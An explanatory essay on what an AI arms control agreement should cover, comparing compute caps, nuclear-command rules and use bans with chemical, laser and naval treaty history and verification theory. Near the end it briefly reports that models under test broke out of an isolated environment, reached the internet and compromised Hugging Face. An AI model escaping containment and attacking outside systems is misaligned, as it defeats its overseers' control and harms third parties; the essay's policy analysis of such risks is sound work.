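# What AI arms control should regulate: general AI development, nuclear applications or particular uses

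## What could an AI arms control agreement cover?

AI arms control is the effort to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in war through agreements between states. Armed forces have many uses for AI. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, target recommendations, vehicles that steer and find targets by themselves, and routine office work. The worry is about machines that kill the wrong people or make a crisis between two nuclear powers move faster than their leaders can think, so hardly anyone wants a treaty to cover office work.

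States therefore need to settle an agreement's *scope*, or what it covers. They could limit the development of advanced AI for any purpose, the role of AI in nuclear weapons systems, or particular military uses. This choice is harder than it was for nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, collects critics' objections to comparing the two technologies, including that nuclear weapons are one narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses across the whole economy.

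### Arms control and its neighbours

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) defines arms control as agreements by which states control how they research, develop, produce, field or use certain weapons, features of weapons, applications of weapons or delivery vehicles. The agreement can be a treaty, an informal arrangement or an unspoken understanding, such as the restraint that the United States and the Soviet Union showed over anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War.

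Measures that fit this definition restrict different things. A *non-proliferation* treaty, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tries to stop the underlying technology from spreading. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions prohibit the weapons without restricting the underlying technology. A limitation treaty allows a weapon but caps the number, as New START did for American and Russian nuclear warheads until it expired in February 2026. Other rules let states own a weapon but restrict how they may use it in war. Non-proliferation is therefore a form of arms control, but it suits AI poorly. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that anyone could "bottle up" a technology that civilian engineers develop and businesses everywhere want.

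*Export controls* do not require the agreement of the state they target. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made with American equipment in factories outside the United States. This was not arms control in the sense above, because China had not agreed to the restrictions and the United States had accepted no limits itself. An arms control agreement could still include export controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement whose members would deny AI chips to states that do not join.

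*Confidence-building measures* are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, in the hope of avoiding an accidental war. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan argues that this is not arms control, because it does not restrain either country's AI work, change the balance of power, or include enforcement or *verification*, which is how parties judge whether the others are keeping an agreement.

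Whether a measure counts as arms control depends more on whether it sets a limit than on whether it includes verification. Lamberth and Scharre adapted their article from *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a longer study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. That study counts several agreements without any formal verification system as arms control, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, likewise distinguish arms control, which works through agreed limits and reductions, from confidence-building, which works through transparency and cooperation.

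In practice, people use the term "arms control" more loosely than this. Fujimoto and Benz themselves describe a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction as a prominent example of military AI arms control. Under this proposal, states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. It fits Lamberth and Scharre's definition badly because it relies on threats and can work without anyone accepting a limit.

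### A few terms from AI

Much of the argument about scope depends on how developers make AI systems. The argument often concerns *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task. Such a model is a network of simple computing units, and its *weights* are the strengths of the connections between them. In *training*, a program feeds the model examples and adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes.

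The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two main stages. Pre-training gives the model a broad base of knowledge from billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adapts the model to particular tasks. One method is *reinforcement learning*, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. One version is used for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. After training, people run the model on new material, which is called *inference*.

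*Compute* is the amount of computation used for training or inference, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic calculations. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

Training a model takes far more compute than using it once, and a developer has to gather thousands of chips to do it. Lamberth and Scharre therefore concluded in 2023 that training is the best point at which to control access. Their argument still holds, though less clearly than it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when people use them, and less from larger models alone.

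Weights are also just data, so anyone who has them can copy them, run the model, and retrain it for a new purpose without repeating the expensive first stage of training. Some developers publish their weights, which makes a model "open-weight". Others lose control of them, as Meta did when someone leaked the weights of its LLaMA language model on the website 4chan after the company had tried to restrict access. Missiles do not spread this way. A limit on training therefore comes too late for any model that already exists.

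### Three scopes

Three invented clauses give an idea of how far apart the possible agreements lie.

- **General scope:** No party shall carry out, or permit, an AI training run above a stated size.
- **Nuclear scope:** No party shall give an AI system any part in the decision to launch nuclear weapons.
- **Use scope:** No party shall use a weapon that selects and attacks people without human approval.

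A clause on general AI development would apply equally to an army and to a company that trains a model to design medicines. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a full agreement of this kind. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is about a hundredth the size of the largest runs of 2025. Their main aim is to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, which they fear could cause human extinction. They also expect the agreement to reduce the danger of war between states.

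A clause like this strains the definition of arms control, since a language model is not a weapon. It looks more like non-proliferation, which controls the underlying technology. The best reason to count it anyway is Lamberth and Scharre's observation that large general-purpose models have security-relevant abilities by default, such as the ability to help someone mount a cyber, chemical or biological attack. If the dangerous abilities arrive together with the useful ones, a state that wants to limit the dangerous ones may have to limit the whole model.

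The nuclear clause concerns *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack, inform leaders and transmit nuclear orders. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reported in September 2026 that experts from both countries had proposed going further. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants explicit red lines against AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacks nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. The sample clause covers only AI within a state's own nuclear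 system, but an agreement could instead or also cover AI used against another state's system.

The use clause forbids one military use of AI and does not restrict models, chips or laboratories. It is difficult because "approval" is ambiguous. An officer might study each target for ten minutes or tap a screen every two seconds, and both could count as approval. Jiang raises the same problem in urging a shared definition of "meaningful human control", the usual but disputed standard for how much a person must know, decide and be able to stop when a machine applies force. Without a shared definition, two countries could sign the same text and build very different weapons.

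A broader agreement could ban all military AI, but this would be impractical. CNAS compares it to nineteenth-century states promising to fight without any industrial technology. Much military AI does routine work, such as predicting when an engine needs repair. People also disagree about which software counts as AI, so a rule of "no AI" would be less clear to soldiers than "no gas" was.

### The stage at which a limit applies

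Each clause also applies at a particular stage in a system's life, which Lamberth and Scharre's definition divides into research, development, production, fielding and use. A ceiling on training applies at development. Scher and colleagues would also limit research, because better algorithms would otherwise let smaller training runs produce equally capable models. The nuclear clause applies at fielding, so a state could build a launch-decision system and test it for years without breaking any rule until it connected the system to its forces. The use clause applies last, so a state could stockpile thousands of autonomous weapons and remain in compliance until it attacked someone with them.

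Changing a single verb can change the stage at which a clause applies. If the use clause said "develop" instead of "use", it would cover work in research laboratories, and negotiators would have to distinguish software that finds people to shoot them from software that finds pedestrians to avoid them. Limits at an early stage tend to restrict civilian work in this way, while limits at a late stage avoid this problem but let a state come very close to what is banned without breaking the rules.

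Lamberth and Scharre warn that a state could turn a permitted AI system into a forbidden one by updating its software after inspectors leave, which is much quicker than building another missile. Production is barely a separate stage for an AI model, because copying the weights costs almost nothing. A numerical cap like New START's would therefore have to count something physical, such as chips or drones.

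### One model under several clauses

The scopes also overlap. A defence ministry might acquire one general-purpose model and use it to write software, sort satellite images and propose targets. The general clause would apply only to the model's training, and only if the training run was large enough. The use clause would apply only if the proposed targets went to a weapon with no person in between. If some of the satellite images showed a rival's missile sites, and the sorted images went to officers who advise on nuclear retaliation, the nuclear clause might apply too, but lawyers could dispute whether sorting images is a "part in the decision".

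Fujimoto and Benz describe partnerships between defence contractors and leading AI companies, which make it likely that the most advanced general-purpose models will end up in military tools. They also describe the Pentagon's Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, which aims to connect information and commanders across all the armed services, using AI to organise and analyse the incoming information. One of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

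A limit on general AI development would not make restrictions on particular uses unnecessary, even where the two overlap. A small model, trained far below any limit that negotiators are likely to choose, may be enough to steer a drone towards a person. Every state could therefore comply fully with the development limit while its army did what the restrictions on use forbid.

### Feasibility and effectiveness

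Two tests help to compare the scopes. *Feasibility* is whether states could agree on a limit, define it and check compliance. *Effectiveness* is how much danger the limit would remove if everyone kept it. The chance that someone cheats therefore counts under feasibility.

Lamberth and Scharre use a similar pair of factors, desirability and feasibility, to explain why some treaties succeed and others collapse. They count an agreement as successful if it changes what states do. Such an agreement could still leave the world about as dangerous as before, so effectiveness needs to be tested separately.

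A proposal can be easy to agree on partly because it would remove little danger. Lamberth and Scharre find that arms control works most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, so governments will most readily give up what they had little wish to do. A promise never to let a machine launch nuclear weapons may be an example. It would be easy to sign but hard to verify, since, as CNAS notes, an adversary probably could not observe what role AI plays in another state's nuclear command. How much danger it would remove depends on whether any government was tempted to let a machine make the decision, and on how much of the risk comes from AI elsewhere in the nuclear system.

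Finke (2026) concludes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training compute would not pause AI development, even if the parties set it below the amounts that developers commonly use, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. A cap that every state obeyed would therefore provide less safety each year unless the parties kept lowering it or also limited research.

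## How have treaties handled technology that has many uses and keeps changing?

States faced this problem with the industrial technologies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The engines that drove ships and lorries also drove submarines and bombers, and a chemical industry could make poison gas. Lamberth and Scharre point out that no treaty of that period tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. Governments instead restricted which weapons armies could build or how they could use them. Some of these limits have lasted more than a century, while others collapsed within months of a war starting.

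### Which limits have held

A 2022 CNAS study by Scharre and Lamberth examined why some limits on weapons last and others fail. Its summary table lists 44 attempts at restraint, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Scharre and Lamberth give no rule for choosing the entries, and the table omits cases in which states never tried to limit a weapon, which they say is the usual outcome. They also adapted their criteria for what makes limits succeed from earlier work on historical weapons bans by Sean Watts and Rebecca Crootof. The cases are therefore more useful as illustrations of the criteria than as a test of them.

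The criteria fall under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which covers cruel injuries, indiscriminate killing and threats to political or strategic stability. Feasibility depends on whether the limit is clear, whether armed forces can keep to it in practice, whether others can see that they do, and how few states need to agree. Legal status makes little difference. In wartime, states keep to a limit mostly because they fear the enemy will answer a violation in kind.

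The ban on **blinding lasers** is one success. In the early 1990s, lasers that could permanently blind soldiers seemed close to being used in battle, and in 1995 states banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to do so. Many armed forces could build such a weapon, but CNAS found that none had fielded one. The ban's narrowness explains this better than the horror of blinding does, since killing the same soldier remains lawful. Armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so they gave up little. The ban also sets no limit on a laser's power or other technical features, so a new laser design cannot make it obsolete.

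**Poison gas** appears in the table as both a failure and a success. An 1899 declaration banned projectiles that spread asphyxiating gas. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 canisters by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine towards French and British lines. Germany argued that a canister was not a projectile. Britain soon used chlorine too, and by the end of the war gas had killed about 90,000 people.

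The 1925 Geneva Protocol then banned the use of gas in war, whatever the means of delivery. All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons, yet they hardly used them on the battlefield, apart from Japan's limited attacks in China. A treaty existed in both wars, so the treaty alone cannot explain why armies used gas far less in the second. CNAS argues that by 1939 governments knew that gas would not win a war and that the enemy would retaliate. In 1915 they did not know this, and they were desperate to break the stalemate. Governments now are closer to the position of 1915, since nobody knows how useful AI would be in a war between major powers.

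**Limits on bombing cities** failed, and the military value of bombing does not explain this well. A 1907 rule banned the bombardment of "undefended" towns. Air defences later proved so weak that almost any city was defenceless in practice, but Germany could still claim in 1939 that Warsaw had defences and was a lawful target. Britain and Germany both feared attacks on their own cities and at first held back from attacking each other's. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Hitler launched the Blitz. Factories and railway stations stood in cities, and bombers could not reliably hit them without also hitting the city around them, so neither government could keep its own forces within the limits.

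Limits on **submarines** failed for a similar reason. Maritime law required a warship to warn a merchant ship and provide for its crew's safety before sinking it. A submarine that surfaced to warn a ship lost its main protection, and it had no room for another ship's crew. German submarines mostly obeyed the rule early in the First World War. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to treat any approaching submarine as hostile, and in 1917 Germany declared unrestricted submarine warfare. States wrote the same rule into agreements in 1930 and 1936, but it collapsed again in the Second World War.

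In the CNAS table, complete bans have done better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Three entries concern treaties that regulated a weapon's use without banning it. The table lists those on submarines and land mines as failures and the one on incendiary weapons as a mixed success. An AI clause that permits a weapon only when an officer approves each target would be the same kind of rule.

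However, the criteria can accommodate exceptions. The bans on land mines and cluster munitions sound simple, but their definitions contain long lists of exemptions. American and Soviet missile treaties had complicated rules and still worked, which the study attributes to their having only two parties and applying in peacetime. With this many factors, one will fit almost any outcome, so the criteria are more useful for finding the weak point in a proposal than for predicting whether it will succeed.

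### Why states refuse inspections

CNAS treats verification as one factor among several, while Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat it as the main obstacle. They argue that because arming is expensive, two rivals would both gain by negotiating the result that an arms race would produce and keeping the money. Rivals are usually said to forgo such deals because each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors in. They therefore ask why states so often refuse inspections.

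Their model has two states. State B can try to arm in secret, and state A watches and offers B better terms in return for restraint. If A relies only on its own satellites and spies, and if one ignores the discount that states put on future gains, a deal can hold when:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat. It is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds (λ), multiplied by what B would gain from the new weapons (G), minus the cost of the attempt (k). The left-hand side is what B expects to lose by cheating. S is the value that the deal creates, which is the most that A can offer B. B loses S if the attempt succeeds and becomes obvious, or if A detects the attempt first (with probability τ).

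Suppose an attempt has a 10% chance of success and costs 1, the weapons would be worth 50, and the deal is worth 20. B's temptation is then 4, and its expected loss is 2 + 18τ, where τ is the chance that A detects an unsuccessful attempt. The deal holds if A can detect at least one in nine unsuccessful attempts.

If A's spies cannot reliably detect violations, B has to admit inspectors. But inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles also see how to attack the base. A may learn enough to do better by breaking the deal and exploiting B's weaknesses, in which case B will refuse to let the inspectors in. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to reassure A without endangering B, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

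Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections of its weapons programmes. They argue that Iraq had nothing to hide but believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not accept arms limits without inspections. The naval treaty of 1922, the most successful agreement of those years, limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

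During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself, and the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests. CNAS describes how, in the talks on keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed, the Soviet Union wanted every installation there open to inspection. The United States objected because this would have exposed its non-nuclear installations, and the parties agreed to rely on their own observation.

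Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home block agreements because the inspections both states can accept are too weak to satisfy the hawks. They may be right, but their reply makes the two explanations hard to tell apart, since both predict that states will refuse the same agreements.

The model also assumes that monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm, which fits AI poorly. An undeclared missile is itself a violation, but a busy data centre may only be running weather forecasts. A few false alarms could destroy an agreement that everyone was keeping.

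Better sensors do not necessarily solve the problem, because they can help states find military targets as well as check compliance. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about small satellites and AI itself.

### Telling military technology from civilian

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) argues that two properties of a technology affect how severe this trade-off is. *Distinguishability* is how easily an outsider can tell a military version of the technology from a civilian one. When the two look alike, states need better intelligence or more intrusive inspections to detect cheating. The paper defines *integration* as how widely and deeply the technology is used in the armed forces and the civilian economy. When a technology is highly integrated, inspectors who come to look at one thing can learn about many others.

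Long-range rockets have low integration, because they have few uses beyond striking distant targets and launching satellites. An inspector at a rocket factory would learn little about the rest of the economy. Ships have high integration, and an inspector in a shipyard might see vessels that the treaty did not cover. The 1922 treaty could still limit battleships because they were easy to tell apart from cargo ships, so inspectors did not have to enter the shipyards. Control is hardest when a technology is both hard to distinguish and widely integrated, because states then need intrusive inspections, which would also expose the most about activities the treaty does not cover.

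Vaynman and Volpe publish a code book and a dataset that classify technologies by both properties. For AI, the classification depends on exactly what a treaty clause limits.

| Scope | Could an outsider tell forbidden from permitted? | How integrated is the technology? | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Partly: large training runs need many chips, but their purpose is invisible | Very widely | Whether the relevant technology is AI as a whole or a few very large computing sites |
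| Nuclear | Hardly at all | Narrowly, so far | Whether low integration makes inspections any safer |
| Use | Hardly at all if the rule concerns software, more easily if it concerns hardware | Widely | Whether the rule should cover a visible class of weapon |

One advantage of limiting general AI development is that the limit applies to military and civilian models alike, so inspectors need to know only how large a training run is, not what the model is for. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 similarly banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres whether or not they carried nuclear warheads, because a missile's range is easier to check than its warhead.

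Integration is harder to judge. AI as a whole is widely used, but the largest training runs need specialised sites, which could reasonably be classed as a niche technology. But those sites may also serve banks, hospitals and armed forces, whose secrets an inspector might see. An article for War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy website, applies Coe and Vaynman's trade-off to AI. It adds that some Cold War agreements rested on both sides accepting rough equality, and that rivals have less reason for restraint in a race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly.

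Vaynman and Volpe's theory does not fully account for AI in nuclear command. Rivals could hardly observe limits on it, so distinguishability is very low. Integration is also low, because a nuclear command system serves one mission and few states have one. The theory implies that low integration should make inspections fairly safe, because inspectors would see few other secrets. But low integration helps little here, because inspecting the system itself is dangerous. A state's nuclear deterrent depends on that system, so the state would be extremely reluctant to let a rival examine it. American plans to connect nuclear command to the rest of the armed forces would also raise integration over time.

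How easily a rule on a particular use can be checked depends heavily on its wording. Lamberth and Scharre note that a "smart" weapon can look the same as a "dumb" one, so a ban on certain software would be hard to check. They suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban all small armed drones, however the drones find their targets. Outsiders could then see violations much more easily, but armies would also lose drones that a person steers.

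### How the Chemical Weapons Convention copes

Chemistry is among the technologies most deeply integrated into civilian life. Chlorine and phosgene were both used as weapons in the First World War, but water companies also use chlorine to kill bacteria, and manufacturers use phosgene to make plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore bans chemicals according to their purpose. It defines any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks can legally keep chlorine to treat water, but the convention bans putting it in artillery shells. Because the definition covers any toxic chemical, the ban also applies to those invented after the treaty was written.

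The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban is so broad that it gives inspectors little guidance on where to look, so the treaty adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules. These determine most of what members must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no civilian use, such as the nerve agent sarin, and a member may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene. Members can change the lists without ratifying a new treaty. If the executive council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change counts as approved. If a member objects, the conference of all members decides.

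The lists have still lagged behind events. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet scientists decades earlier. Members did not add novichoks to Schedule 1 until November 2019. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, presents this as a difficult process that needed the agreement of the state that had invented the agents. The delay did less damage than it might have because the general definition already made a novichok weapon illegal. Listing added the duty to declare the chemicals and admit inspectors. Nelson (2022) argues in *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* that control lists more widely are falling behind as innovation speeds up.

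Canfil contrasts the convention, which runs to more than 200 pages, with the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which has about 350 words. For five decades, states applied the protocol to new chemical weapons without amending it. Canfil explains this by distinguishing *general* wording, which still works as technology changes, from *vague* wording, which does not. A general term names a broad category, so people can ask whether something new belongs to it. The word "gas", for example, also covers gases invented later. A vague term has unclear limits, so every government can find a reading that suits it.

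To test this, Canfil ran a writing contest in which 450 legal professionals advised on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. The experiment varied the wording of the treaty, the novelty of the technology and whether the client government wanted a permissive answer. General wording pushed the lawyers towards the same restrictive reading, even when the client would have preferred another, partly because they did not want the client to look like a violator. This is evidence only about what lawyers advise, and governments sometimes ignore their lawyers. Still, it helps to reconcile CNAS's conclusion that limits need clarity with Canfil's conclusion that detail makes them brittle, because a limit such as "no gas" is clear without being detailed.

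For AI, "software that chooses targets" is a general term and "meaningful human control" is a vague one. A general term can ban too much, however. Armies lost little from a complete ban on gas because they had few other uses for it in battle, but a complete ban on software that chooses targets would also cover the systems that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles.

The convention's record is good. CNAS reports that by 2022 members had destroyed 99% of their declared stockpiles under inspection, although Syria used chemical weapons both before and after it joined. The purpose-based definition doesn't fully explain this record, because most armies had already concluded by 1993 that gas had little military value.

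### A purpose-based rule for AI

A rule on the same model might read as follows.

- No party shall develop, hold or use an AI system for the purpose of selecting and attacking people without human approval.
- Parties may develop and hold AI systems for other purposes, as long as the type and number of systems fit those purposes.
- A technical body shall keep a list of systems that parties must declare, and may amend it by a simplified procedure.

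A ban based on what AI is used for would not restrict medical and commercial AI, and would cover methods nobody has thought of yet. The blinding-laser ban is a precedent, since it also depends on what the weapon is for.

Compliance with the rule would be harder to verify for AI than for chemicals. Chemical inspectors can infer purpose from quantity, since testing gas masks doesn't require tonnes of nerve agent. Quantity is a much weaker clue with AI, because a single model can be copied to ten thousand drones. A model that sorts photographs of vehicles could later choose which vehicles to attack, with no change that an outsider could see.

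General-purpose models pose a deeper problem because they can gain dangerous abilities along with useful ones. If nobody intended a model to be a weapon, a rule based on purpose would not apply until someone used it as one. Such a rule would miss most of the danger that concerns people who fear advanced AI itself, such as Scher and colleagues. They need a limit that applies whatever the developer intends.

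States could also use a permitted purpose as cover for building a weapon. The chemical treaty lets members keep small amounts of nerve agent to develop protection against it, and the one-tonne limit stops them from building up an arsenal this way. A state might similarly build an AI system that attacks nuclear command networks to test its own defences. That system would be as useful for attack as for defence, and there is no obvious equivalent of the one-tonne limit for AI.

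A list of AI systems would go out of date faster than a list of chemicals. Sarin will always have the same structure, but developers can retrain a listed model and rename it. The technical body could instead list features, such as the amount of compute used in training or the score on a test of dangerous abilities. It would then have to revise the figures as developers learned to build equally capable systems with less compute.

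The use of a technology can also drift from its original purpose. CNAS suspects that if armies used lasers for other purposes and incidentally blinded people, they would soon start blinding people deliberately. Similarly, an AI system meant only to recommend targets could end up effectively choosing them if busy officers stopped questioning its recommendations.

A purpose-based rule is best suited to nuclear applications. "Deciding to launch nuclear weapons" is a narrow purpose with no civilian version, so negotiators would not have to write exemptions for industry. It would still be unclear whether the rule covered systems that advise the people making that decision.

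### Why states wait

The best time to limit a weapon may be before anyone has it. Lamberth and Scharre observe that armed forces give up a weapon more easily when they do not yet depend on it, and states agreed early to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and off the seabed. Such agreements are uncommon, for a reason Justin Key Canfil calls "the opacity trap" in the title of a 2026 article.

Canfil (2019) argues in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in 2026, that secrecy discourages leading states from seeking early limits on new technology. A leading state hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, but its rivals are secretive too, so it cannot tell how close behind they are. As long as it believes its lead is safe, it sees no reason to bargain that lead away. By the time it discovers that others are catching up, the technology is usually emerging or already in service, and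 the leader is stuck in a competition it cannot win. Only an unusually far-sighted state, with reason to expect a short lead, will want limits in advance. Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, data on anticipatory agreements since 1850, and case studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

The British International Studies Association (BISA) has published an account that puts more weight on states' interests. New technologies tend to be unevenly distributed, and the states that invent them tend to want different rules from everyone else. If Canfil is right, governments could make early limits more likely by helping one another see how far each has progressed. But if the leading state simply prefers to stay ahead, better information might only confirm that it has something to lose from limits.

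AI may be less opaque than earlier military technologies. Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, points out that the relevant standards and testing practices are partly public because AI has commercial origins. The centre also thinks that people exaggerate the problem of how fast AI changes. It argues that reducing military risk depends on how quickly armed forces can absorb AI, and that they absorb it slowly enough for an agreement made now to remain relevant for years. This argument applies better to limits on fielding and use than to limits on development, because a company can train a more capable model without waiting for any army to change its procedures.

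## What would a limit on general AI development have to define?

People who want to limit AI development itself usually fear that somebody will build a system nobody can control, or that one state will get so far ahead that no rival can resist it. Rules on particular uses would come too late in either case. A ban on autonomous weapons binds ministers and officers, but it wouldn't restrain a system that had stopped obeying them. A state with a decisive lead could break the ban without fearing retaliation, and that fear is usually what keeps armies to such limits in war.

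Scher and colleagues add a practical reason to step in before training. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments have to control every copy in use as well as the training of new models. They also doubt that anyone can predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so they would rather stop too early than too late.

Experts disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Nobody has built such a system, so these figures are opinions rather than measurements. The evidence of smaller failures of control is firmer. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and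 compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. This was very far from a catastrophe, but no rule on military use would have applied, because it happened during a company's own testing.

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a similar ban in a bill. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence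 worldwide. The bill has not become law, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass.

A treaty would have to define its limit by something measurable during AI development. The word "superintelligence" alone is not enough, because inspectors cannot examine a system that does not exist yet.

### What the draft agreement defines

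Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute, with a ceiling of 10^24 operations and an approval scheme for runs above 10^22. Each threshold depends on several other definitions.

The draft has to define a *training run*. Its definition includes any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so a developer cannot avoid the ceiling by calling the work fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The draft also has to specify how to count operations, because chips can work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. It counts the operations both as performed and as converted to a standard 16-bit format, then uses the higher figure.

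Existing models need a separate rule. Many of them took more than 10^24 operations to train, and a state could keep improving one without starting a new run of that size. The draft therefore treats all further training of existing models as post-training and caps it at 10^23 operations.

The draft also defines a hardware limit. It bans any cluster of chips outside monitored facilities that has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. The rule would affect few private individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would exceed the limit, so it would affect many organisations.

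The hardware rule helps enforce the ceiling on new models much more than the ceiling on retraining old ones. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that a training run gets half of a chip's top speed. At that rate, a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would take about four years to reach 10^24 operations, which makes a secret run of that size impractical. But it would reach 10^23 in about five months and 10^22 in about two weeks.

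The draft's research restrictions would stop work that makes general AI models more capable or the agreement harder to verify. Training runs above 10^22 operations could use only techniques on an approved list. The restricted methods include model designs, training algorithms and ways of preparing data, but not methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as better prompting. This gap matters because developers have recently improved results a lot by letting trained models compute for longer.

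At first, inspectors with physical access to the chips would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips would later make some inspections unnecessary.

Under the draft agreement, people could still use existing models, and anyone could train a small model without permission. The draft explicitly exempts AI with a single safe application, such as driving a car. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would still mean giving up benefits from more advanced AI, imposing costs on industry and surrendering the American lead. They think the halt might have to last for decades.

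Their definition of AI covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. They concede that this may be too broad, since the agreement should not apply to a spellchecker. They err on the broad side because a treaty that covered only machine learning would give researchers an incentive to look for another route to superintelligence, perhaps one that needed far fewer chips.

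The draft is also designed to avoid the slowness of earlier treaties. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change the compute thresholds immediately. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

### How a compute threshold ages

Those powers would be used often, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the effect by comparing leading models' capabilities with the compute used to train them, then using statistics to estimate how much of the improvement came from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the efficiency gain at about sixfold a year. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate of threefold.

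If a model needs C operations today and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, then after t years an equally capable model needs:

C ÷ g^t

The table applies this to a model that takes 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest runs of 2025.

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency grows threefold a year | Operations needed if efficiency grows sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
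| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

A developer could fit a model of that ability under the 10^24 ceiling after about two years and seven months at the sixfold rate, or a little over four years at the threefold rate.

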